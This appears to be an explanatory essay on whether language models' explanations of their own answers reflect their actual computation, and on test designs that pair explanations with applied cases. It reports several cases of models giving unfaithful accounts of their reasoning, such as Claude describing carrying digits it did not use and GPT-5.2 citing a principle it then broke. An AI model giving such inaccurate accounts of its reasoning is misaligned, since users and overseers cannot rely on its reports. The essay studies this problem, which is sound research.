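The doctor could also ask the model how it reached its diagnosis. She would get a fluent explanation, but she couldn't tell whether it described what the model had actually done. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can sometimes check, and their best-known example is a model adding 36 and 59.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

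*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59. Its explanation described carrying the 1, but the model had combined an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95.

This method always gives the true sum when the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away, because the true sum is then the nearest number with that last digit. Here the estimate was 3 away. An estimate of 88 would have led to the wrong answer, since the nearest number ending in 5 is 85.

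Claude's account was partly right, because the model seems to have memorised single-digit sums such as 6 + 9, as people do. But the account left out the estimate, and the trace showed no carrying.

A single neuron in a model responds to many unrelated things, so to get the trace, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude using 30 million replacement units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. For each question, the researchers calculated how much every active feature contributed to later ones and dropped the minor contributions, which left a diagram of the main steps from question to answer. Since the diagram describes the imitation, they suppressed or swapped the same features in Claude to see whether its output changed as they expected from the diagram.

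In one of these tests, Claude read a list of academic references and had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 became active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998. The feature therefore contributes to arithmetic even when the text contains no written sum.

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they think they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The imitation is imperfect, and it doesn't explain how the model moves information from one word to another. So we have good evidence that the two pathways exist, but weaker evidence that nothing like carrying happens alongside them.

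Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations, and it learned to add as training adjusted its internal numbers so that it predicted the right answers. This process doesn't require Claude's explanation of addition to match how it adds.

Sometimes a model's explanation does match how it reached its answer. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In the trace, features for preeclampsia, a word that wasn't in the prompt, led to features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's top suggestion changed to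 decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Claude's explanation was therefore at least partly faithful, though this was a textbook case and much less puzzling than the doctor's.

### Many mechanisms, loosely connected

Queloz and Beckmann think the addition case is typical of how language models work. A model processes text in layers, and each layer contains many small mechanisms that add their results to a shared list of numbers. Later mechanisms use those results, and no central process resolves conflicts between them. Several mechanisms can also do the same job. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers disable the part that copies her name, other parts copy it instead.

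If a model can use several sets of mechanisms for one task, it can also use separate sets for two tasks on the same subject, such as adding and explaining addition. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "cross-capacity integration" for the degree to which such abilities go together and draw on the same principles, and they think people have much more of it than current models do. GPT-4o's correct explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme and its failure to write one are consistent with low integration.

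Weak integration makes a model's failures harder to interpret. When a person fails at something, we usually infer that they don't understand it. Queloz and Beckmann give four reasons why a model might fail even though it contains a sound procedure:

- The procedure stays inactive. Llama 3, for example, has arithmetic shortcuts that work only for certain ranges of numbers.
- The procedure runs, but the model applies it to the case incorrectly.
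- Less reliable mechanisms outweigh it. One model could judge whether an argument was logically valid, but implausible premises such as "all vegetations are institutions" pulled it towards the wrong verdict.
- The model has to answer at once and has too little room to compute, which reasoning mode can remedy.

The second reason comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), who trained a small model to predict each turn of a Manhattan taxi from its starting point, destination and previous turns. The model nearly always predicted legal turns. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its predictions included some physically impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. The model's performance also fell sharply when they forced it to turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real map.

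Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later looked inside the model and found an accurate map of Manhattan. The errors that Vafa and colleagues had attributed to a bad map came from the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position. On detours and unusually long journeys, that mechanism's signal was too weak, so the model sometimes placed the taxi at the wrong junction and made an illegal turn.

Success at a task doesn't show that a model understands it. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But some actors' names appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones, and the model was using the names to classify a review before it had fully processed the text. Replacing an actor's name with one that had the opposite association often reversed the classification.

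Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding by what produces an answer. They say a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject, are correctly activated by the case, and control what the model writes. Several mechanisms can do this together even if each is unreliable alone, so Claude's mix of an estimate and a last digit could qualify. Understanding can vary in depth, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, and in how reliably the circuitry controls the model's behaviour. The taxi model has a good map, but on detours the map doesn't reliably control its driving. When it drives through a building, it doesn't understand what it is doing, even on this generous definition.

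Queloz and Beckmann's definition differs from the working definition of understanding as a connected set of abilities. They treat explaining and doing as separate abilities, so researchers have to find out whether understanding carries over from one to the other. That seems right for deciding whether to trust a particular output. But it gives up the connection that lets us infer from a student's explanation what else the student can do. The definition is also hard to apply, because most of the evidence about circuitry comes from small models, and a doctor can't inspect a model's circuitry at all.

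### Predicting a model from its explanations

Researchers can also test explanations without looking inside the model, because a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. It gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it answers no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

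GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and most Moroccans are Muslims who don't eat pork. When researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. Its explanation was plausible, which in this research means it was factually correct and logically coherent. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but needs to know what the model does to judge faithfulness. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible explanations were and how well they predicted the model's other answers. Training models to give explanations that people approve of may therefore not make those explanations more faithful.

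Overall, readers' predictions from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations were right about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, because readers might have done as well without the explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had predictors guess both with and without the explanation, and measured how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

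gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

Even a large gain wouldn't prove that an explanation describes the model's computation. Anyone who believed Claude's claim that it adds by carrying would correctly predict its answers to most other sums. The test is better at exposing unfaithful explanations, which it does when a model breaks the rule it has just stated. Even then, one contradiction may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, because Qwen3-32B is inconsistent, even a perfect predictor of its answers would reach a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency can't account for most of the shortfall from 100%.

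Explanations can also score lower on this measure because the model has become easier to predict without them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to behave as its explanations said it would. Afterward, even predictors who hadn't read the explanations were more accurate, improving from 73% to 78.5%. This left less room for the explanations to improve predictions, so their score fell.

### Where explanations helped

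Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most drawn from real records. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted its verdict on another patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. Explanations from every model improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy.

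But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contain information specific to that model by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The last column shows the share of the gain that remained after the replacement.

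| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those from other models, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But a model with no access to how the first one had decided could provide around nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the explanations' usefulness seems to come from good general sense about why someone would give that answer.

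All the predictors in that study were models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. They used yes-or-no questions and altered them in ways that linguists study, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds" or questioning an assumption. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy at predicting the answers by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. These gains may be inflated, because the models could decline to guess when they had too little information, which probably lowered their accuracy more often when they had no explanation.

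With the explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. They had already seen each question once without the explanation, so some of the extra confidence could come from seeing the question again. Still, Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern when readers judged whether a model's answers were correct.

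### Where explanations didn't help

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for surprising behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrote that a short piece of code returned random numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

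The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain their own surprising behaviour. Five simulator models then predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour. None did better with the explanations than by reading the original conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations that the agent had backed with experiments. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations had become confident and specific about which edits would matter, but they were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict a good deal from the conversation, so believing a wrong explanation reduced their accuracy more.

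### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they and Mayne and colleagues disagree because they used different tasks. A patient record lists a few factors and the next patient differs in one or two, so a model's explanation that mentions some of the factors is likely to cover whatever has changed. A conversation about code contains hundreds of details, and if the explanation doesn't mention the names of the inputs, it doesn't help predict what happens when someone changes those names.

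How each study chose its cases probably matters too. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary decisions, for which the obvious reasons are often the real ones, while Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour. A model that explains itself with the reasons people usually give will do well on ordinary decisions and badly on surprising ones.

The two studies also gave their predictors different information to start with. Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only a verdict before they read the explanation, while Karvonen and colleagues' simulators saw the model's full response, which may already have contained its reasons. Hong and Roth found that the predictor's strength matters too, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the untrained explanations didn't help the weak simulators either.

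Older work also found large differences between tasks. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) concluded that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites a study by Limpijankit and colleagues in which explanations helped more on tasks that required a skill than on tasks that required knowledge. An explanation of a skill can state a method that also applies to other cases, but knowing why a model gave one fact is little help in working out which other facts it has learned.

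These results suggest that a model's explanation is a moderately useful guide to its routine decisions. It is least useful when the model has done something strange, which is when people most want an explanation.

### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

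Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, in reasoning mode, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour by drawing on shared beliefs about what usually causes it, not by observing their own minds. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result for models when they swapped explanations. On Nisbett and Wilson's view, people's reports can still be right, as long as people generally recognise the real cause as a cause of that behaviour.

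So unfaithful explanations alone don't show that models differ from people. The addition case does look different, though. A child who adds 36 and 59 on paper remembers carrying the 1, so she can report it. Nisbett and Wilson were writing about causes that people can't observe, not steps they have consciously taken. Claude had answered in one word, so it had no written steps to report. In reasoning mode it would have some, although the television example shows that written steps can also leave out what mattered most.

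### What "why?" asks for

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research argues that a model's explanation can't reflect the parameters and internal activity behind its answer if it has no access to them. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He recommends that chatbots warn users of this and offer arguments for and against an answer instead of explaining how they reached it.

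Within a conversation, a model carries forward some information from its earlier internal states, so a later explanation could in principle draw on them, but there is little evidence that it does so reliably. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models explaining themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found none when they trained models to predict their own behaviour and compared them with other models trained on the same data. The claim that models cannot explain how they reached an answer is probably too strong, but users would be unwise to rely on such explanations.

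One reply to Sarkar is that people who ask "why?" usually want a justification, not a causal history. Someone who asks an engineer why a bridge needs a thicker beam wants to see the load calculation. If the calculation is right, it doesn't matter whether the engineer started from it or from a hunch. Sarkar partly agrees. He notes that people rarely mention psychological or neurological causes when they explain their behaviour, and that their explanations still work well enough. He also thinks someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it.

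The reply works when the reader can check the justification. If the doctor can confirm from the patient's test results that the symptoms fit the proposed disease, it hardly matters how the model reached the diagnosis. But the reply fails when someone needs to know what the decision was based on. A rejected job applicant who wants to know whether age played a part can't find out from a list of good reasons for rejecting people. GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures was a respectable justification for letting the car continue, but it was useless for predicting what the model would do next.

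### What an unfaithful explanation says about understanding

Claude's false account of its method doesn't show that it can't add or explain addition. The same account would have been correct as an explanation of how to add.

But the explanation is much weaker evidence about Claude's other sums than the same words would be from a child. Suppose a child forgets to carry and answers 85. When she explains her working, the teacher can notice the missing step and predict that she will also get 65 for 27 + 48. If Claude's estimate had been 88, it would also have answered 85, but its explanation would probably still have been about carrying. The teacher would learn nothing about the estimate, so she couldn't predict which other sums Claude was likely to get wrong.

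Premise 3 overlooks this gap. We trust people's explanations partly because people tend to use the principles they state. When a model's explanation of its answer is unfaithful, the stated principle and the answer may both be correct, but the correct principle gives little reason to expect a correct answer next time. We then need separate evidence that the model can do the task, such as its results on a varied set of sums.

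A faithful explanation doesn't prove understanding either. For the film-review model, a faithful explanation would have been that it based its verdicts on the actor's name.

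## Designing tests that use explanations

A model's explanation is weak evidence on its own, but an examiner can still use it as one part of a larger test. Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 92% for explaining 100 scientific concepts. To conclude that the model understands science, a reader has to accept a chain of claims:

1. The marks depend on whether the explanations were correct, not on how well they read.
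2. The 100 concepts are a fair sample of science.
3. A model that explains these concepts correctly can also use them.
4. It can use them in the cases that its users will bring.

The test has construct validity, meaning it measures the ability its makers say it measures, only if the whole chain of inferences holds. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites the testing theorist Michael Kane, who held that strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds adds that two well-supported steps may not connect. For example, vendors of legal-research tools cited the tools' design when advertising them as free of hallucinations, but a later study found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

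Developers often don't explain how a test score shows that a model has the ability being tested. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design reflected what users want. Just 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or gave a margin of error. Newer benchmarks may do better.

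*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends stating the intended inference before defending it. For explanations, the inference might be that if a model explains a concept correctly, it will also apply, check and adapt the concept about as reliably as a person who explains it equally well. An experiment could refute this version of premise 3.

### One explanation in place of many answers

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) gives the best reason to ask for explanations, which is that testing understanding with questions alone can take thousands of them. The paper says that a system understands a subject if it gets a good average score on questions drawn at random from that subject and almost never gives a ridiculous answer. Its rule of thumb is that 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average, but checking how rare ridiculous answers are takes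 about 10,000.

If a model gets a fraction p of all questions wrong, the chance that it answers n random questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, an examiner needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The model must answer 299 questions without a mistake, or 473 if it makes one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a stricter standard for ridiculous answers, a 95% chance of seeing none in 100 questions. To meet it, the model can give ridiculous answers only about 0.05% of the time, and confirming that would take some 5,800 answers in a row without a ridiculous one. They estimate that having a person judge each answer costs $5 to $50, so the test would cost roughly $29,000 to $290,000 for a single subject.

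An explanation can shorten the test because a correct general method covers many questions. In one example, half of a subject's questions are about multiplication and half are about literature. Once the model has given a correct method for multiplying, the examiner can ask only about literature. Each literature question then counts as much as four of the original questions in estimating the average score, and as much as about two in estimating the rate of ridiculous answers.

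Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume here that the model used the method it described, and that it would apply the method reliably to every question the method covers. They call the second assumption even more optimistic than the first. Claude described carrying digits but added another way, so the first assumption was false in that case. The second was false for the seven models in the potemkin study, which misapplied concepts they had defined.

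In November 2023, Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did. They then asked whether B or C started first. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, but ChatGPT gave wrong answers with convincing explanations. Partly for this reason, they count only exact procedures, such as a formula or a computer program, as explanations. A program is safer because the examiner can run it, but running it tests the program and not the model's own answers.

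The examiner therefore has to check whether the model's answers follow its explanation. Showing that they depart from it less than 1% of the time would again take 299 tests, so the explanation doesn't reduce the number of tests needed for that. It does help with the less exact question of whether the model uses the explanation at all or only recites it, because the examiner can use it to choose cases that would reveal the difference.

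Suppose a model that uses its explanation passes each test case 98% of the time, and a model that only recites its explanation passes 50% of the time (these figures are invented). If the results are independent, the first model passes five in a row about 90% of the time and the second about 3%. Five passes are then about 29 times as likely from the model that uses its explanation. But if the cases are so familiar that the reciting model passes each one 80% of the time, five passes are less than three times as likely. A few cases that a reciting model often fails can therefore provide stronger evidence than many that it usually passes.

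### A paired design

These considerations suggest pairing each explanation with tests that the examiner derives from it:

1. Ask the model to explain a concept in a conversation that contains nothing else, and mark the content.
2. Work out what the explanation implies about cases it doesn't mention. Two people should do this separately, before they see the model's answers, and drop any case on which they disagree.
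3. Give the model each case in a new conversation, without the explanation.
4. Mark each answer twice, once for whether it is correct and once for whether it agrees with the explanation.

The new conversations matter because a model can use an earlier explanation as notes. Testing it with the explanation in view is also useful, since a model that passes only then can apply the principle but doesn't use it unprompted. *KLEAR* (2026), a set of tests in Korean, includes a similar comparison. When the researchers supplied the knowledge each question required, most models got at least 83% of the easier application questions right. On harder ones, accuracy ranged from 63% to 94%, and also telling the models how the knowledge applied raised accuracy by 3 to 15 points.

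Marking each answer once for accuracy and once for consistency with the model's explanation separates two kinds of failure. A model that says the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons has implied that London and Sydney are warm at the same time. If it then says that Sydney is warm in December while London is cold, its answer is correct but can't have come from its explanation. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports similar real cases, in which a model's predictions largely matched the data but its stated rule did not. The consistency mark resembles a test of counterfactual simulatability, except that here the model has explained the subject rather than its own answer.

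For the seasons, the cases might be these.

| Test | What the model has to do | What a sound explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying, with a hard negative | Say which of two facts the tilt of a planet's axis accounts for: Sydney is warm in December, and Mars has hotter summers in the south than in the north | Only the first. Mars is much closer to the Sun during its southern summer |
| Constructing an example | Invent a planet whose northern half is warmest when it leans away from its star | The planet needs a slight tilt and an orbit that brings it much closer to the star at that time |
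| Finding a planted error | Correct a good account of Sydney's summer that adds that leaning towards the Sun warms the south by bringing it nearer | Leaning changes the distance by a few thousand kilometres in 150 million, which is far too little |
| Handling an altered rule | Describe London's year if the Earth's axis swung round so that the North Pole always leaned towards the Sun | London would have summer all year, because seasons depend on the axis keeping its direction as the Earth moves |

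A hard negative is a wrong case that looks like a right one. The fact about Mars concerns a planet's summers, so a model that links summer with tilt will probably accept it. Almost any model would reject an easy negative, such as the fact that deserts are hot.

The tests aren't equally strong. Many web pages discuss Sydney's summer and the mistaken idea about distance, so a model may have stored the correction. Far fewer discuss an axis that swings round once a year, so a model is less likely to have stored the answer to that test.

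The examiner can strengthen the last test by asking about London three times, with the real axis, an upright one and the swinging one. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and robots, similarly gives each task three versions of its rule. Each version requires different behaviour in the same situation, so an agent that acts out of habit can get at most one right. Each task also has a multiple-choice question about the rule, which helps to separate agents that misunderstood the rule from those that understood it but failed to carry it out.

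### Concepts that training hasn't covered

Using invented concepts reduces the chance that a model has memorized the answers. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) supplies 4.94 million rules that defy common sense, such as one that says entering a forest sets an entity on fire. But if the prompt states the rule, a model can explain it just by repeating the prompt. The explanation is better evidence of understanding if the model sees only examples and has to work out the rule.

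Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, an easier set, and asked for both the rule and the resulting grid. In one puzzle, the change was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest shapes, with ties settled by the code numbers that stood for colours. This rule happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong grid.

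When the researchers encoded the grids as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of them right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw pictures and the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids. When o3 got pictures instead of numbers, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. An examiner who marked only the grids would have overrated o3's grasp of the intended ideas with numbers and underrated it with pictures.

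The models' stated rules matched the grids they produced in over 90% of cases, whether right or wrong. So the explanations were a good guide to what the models did on each of these puzzles. The study doesn't show whether a model would follow the same rule on another grid, which the paired design tests.

New concepts don't stay new for long, because developers may train later models on published tests. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program to generate such puzzles and used it to make 1,600. Eight models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles, which had been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new ones. Some of the difference may come from training on the old puzzles, but the new ones may also be harder. Evaluators who keep some tests private, or generate fresh ones for each evaluation, don't have to guess whether a model has trained on them.

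### Marking what the explanation contains

The examiner can keep good prose from earning marks by listing the points a correct explanation must contain. For the seasons, there might be four: the axis is tilted, it keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the Sun, the half leaning towards the Sun gets steeper light and longer days, and the other half has the opposite season. Any false statement loses a mark. The schoolgirl's recital would earn two out of four, because it leaves out the fixed direction of the axis and the opposite seasons, which she would need to answer the question about Sydney.

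Model graders have biases, but they can do some of this marking if people check it. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models had to work out the hidden rules of text games. A grading model scored each stated rule from 0 to 2 against the true one, and the researchers separately measured how well the models played. Two people also marked 99 of the stated rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.795, and their agreement with the grading model was 0.84 and 0.79, so the model was about as reliable as a second person. Long explanations may be harder to mark.

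Letting a model write the list of points is riskier. Chen and colleagues examined about 43,000 scored items from a system in use and found that model-written answer keys left out correct answers ten times as often as they included wrong ones. When the keys were tests for computer programs, one remedy was to run each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discard any set that rejected it. This reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the sets. An examiner could similarly try a list of points on several explanations known to be correct.

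The examiner must also rescale the scores to allow for guessing, as with the basketball results, so that guessing earns 0% and a perfect result 100%. A score of 70% then becomes 40% on yes-or-no questions but 60% on questions with four options. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which compares how models generate and evaluate uses of the same concept, reports an adjusted score for this reason. If each concept is marked pass or fail, the examiner can require several correct answers instead. Someone who guesses gets one yes-or-no question right half the time but at least eight out of ten right only 5.5% of the time.

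Researchers should report results with and without reasoning mode separately, as *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) does for all 13 models. The model should explain and take the tests in the same mode, because otherwise a gap between its explanations and its test results may come from the change of mode. Access to tools can also affect scores. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3's score on pictures rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could run Python code, with the level of reasoning unchanged.

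### Giving people the same test

Without human scores, nobody can tell whether a gap between explaining a concept and using it is unusual. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) shows how to collect them under conditions close to the models'. Four people independently answered each of 315 questions with pen and paper, without calculators, web searches or chatbots. They were right 80.3% of the time and typically took about a minute and a half per question.

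The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four people had answered correctly, and selected 136 of the rest. Human accuracy on those was 90.8%. This figure is probably too high, because the same answers helped decide which questions to keep, and a question that people got right partly by luck was more likely to be kept. Testing four new people on the selected questions would give a fairer estimate.

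For a human baseline in the paired design, the same people must explain each concept and take its four tests, so that researchers can measure how often those who explain it well also pass. The group should include people who have barely studied the subject. The likelihood ratio depends on how often people who understand a concept explain it well and how often people who don't understand it do, and a group made up only of experts would show only the first.

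### Joining the scores concept by concept

Suppose a model takes all four tests on each of 100 concepts. It passes classifying on 95, constructing on 90, error-finding on 85 and the altered rule on 80. It could have passed *every* test on anywhere from 50 to 80 concepts, so its average of 87.5 could make its grasp of the concepts look better than it is.

The number of concepts with no failures can't be more than 80, because the model fails the altered rule on 20 of the 100. The lower limit is 50, which occurs if each of the 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50 failures falls on a different concept.

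| How the failures fall | Concepts passed on all four tests | Of the 80 passed on the altered rule, share passed on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| On the same concepts wherever possible | 80 | 100% |
| Independently of one another | about 58 | 73% |
| Never twice on the same concept | 50 | 63% |

The average is 87.5 in every row, but the rows describe very different models. In the first, a model that can handle the altered rule for a concept can also do everything else with that concept. In the second, passing one test gives no information about the others. Premise 3 is about this connection between abilities, which researchers can't detect from the four separate pass rates. They have to record which tests the model passed for each concept and count from those records.

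Joint scores can vary less when one of the tests is very easy. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use that to predict or judge their behaviour. If both figures covered the same items, the joint score would have to be between 26.9% and 27.5%. The gap was much smaller on another set of stories, at most 8.5 points for any model, so results from a single set of tests can be misleading.

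Requiring several passes also lowers the score of anyone who makes occasional slips. If a student has a 95% chance of passing each test and the slips are independent, the student passes all four only 81% of the time. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) deals with this by comparing results on tests of different kinds with results on the same number of tests of one kind. If a model passes four classifying tests on a concept no more often than it passes four different tests, the low joint score probably comes from general unreliability rather than a weak link between abilities.

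Mondorf and colleagues' results show that an average score can hide how consistently a model applies a rule. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. Each puzzle had ten grids, and the model solved at least one in 93.2% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. It would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles if its failures had been scattered at random, and in 63.5% if it had always either grasped a rule completely or missed it. The model therefore seems to have mastered some rules and applied many others unreliably. A few puzzles may have been faulty, although people had checked them all.

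Readers can calculate joint scores only if researchers publish the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be standard practice. Averages can hide changes on individual questions. In an example from Reynolds, adding irrelevant text to benchmark questions typically changed models' average scores by less than one percentage point, but changed scores on individual questions by nearly seven.

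### What such tests cost

Several evaluations use parts of the paired design. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could define concepts and use the same concepts in three ways, which took 3,159 labelled data points. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples, behavioural scientists hired for the study judged the psychological ones, and the researchers marked every definition themselves. Beger and colleagues collected rules and grids from models and compared them with those an earlier study had collected from people, but they had to classify the rules by hand. When four team members separately classified the same 192 rules, they agreed about 85% of the time.

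*PotARCin* comes closest to the full design. It tests whether a model can define each rule, classify examples, generate examples, edit them and work backwards from a result. It also includes 50 new handmade puzzles. Each comes with programs that generate and check examples, and with wrong examples that people made.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a figure of $5 to $50 per marked answer, which allows a rough estimate for 100 concepts. A computer can mark the classifying test, so people would mark four answers per concept: the explanation and the other three tests. That is 400 answers in one reasoning mode or 800 in both, and the 800 would cost $4,000 to $40,000 per model. Asking 299 random questions about each concept would give a much tighter limit on the error rate, but would cost at least $149,500 in a single mode.

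The main expense is paying people. If 20 people each spend 15 minutes on each of 100 concepts, they need 500 hours, which would cost $10,000 at the $20 an hour that *HERO'S JOURNEY* paid its markers. Marking their 8,000 answers would add at least $40,000. Researchers could reuse these scores for every model they test, as long as the questions stayed private. Writing good hard negatives and altered rules would add to the cost, but none of these studies says by how much.

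### Is success at the task enough?

A practical person may object that these tests are unnecessary. On this view, users only need the model to do its job, and they can leave the question of whether it understands to philosophers.

For routine work with results that people can check, it's right to object that they don't need to know whether a model understands. Reynolds imagines an employment-law firm that wants a model to draft memos for its lawyers to review. The firm tries the model on 200 past questions about whether termination clauses are enforceable, and reviewers find a serious defect in one memo. That result meets the firm's standard of 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of memos are defective. The firm can use this result without knowing whether the model understands the law, and it learns more from a trial on its own questions than it would from any benchmark.

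But the same imaginary trial includes 200 questions about how much notice an employer must give, and 18 of those memos are defective after review. Success with one kind of question didn't carry over to another, even within employment law. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about examinations, where a score of 95% on a sample of questions predicts about 95% on more questions *of the same kind*. A user who relies only on past success needs a new trial whenever the work changes.

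The doctor with the puzzling patient can't run such a test, because she doesn't have 200 similar patients to try the model on. She needs a reason to expect that the model can handle a case unlike those it has been tested on, and a claim that it understands is meant to give her one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham add that their definition covers faults that matter to users anyway, such as ridiculous answers and a failure to admit ignorance.

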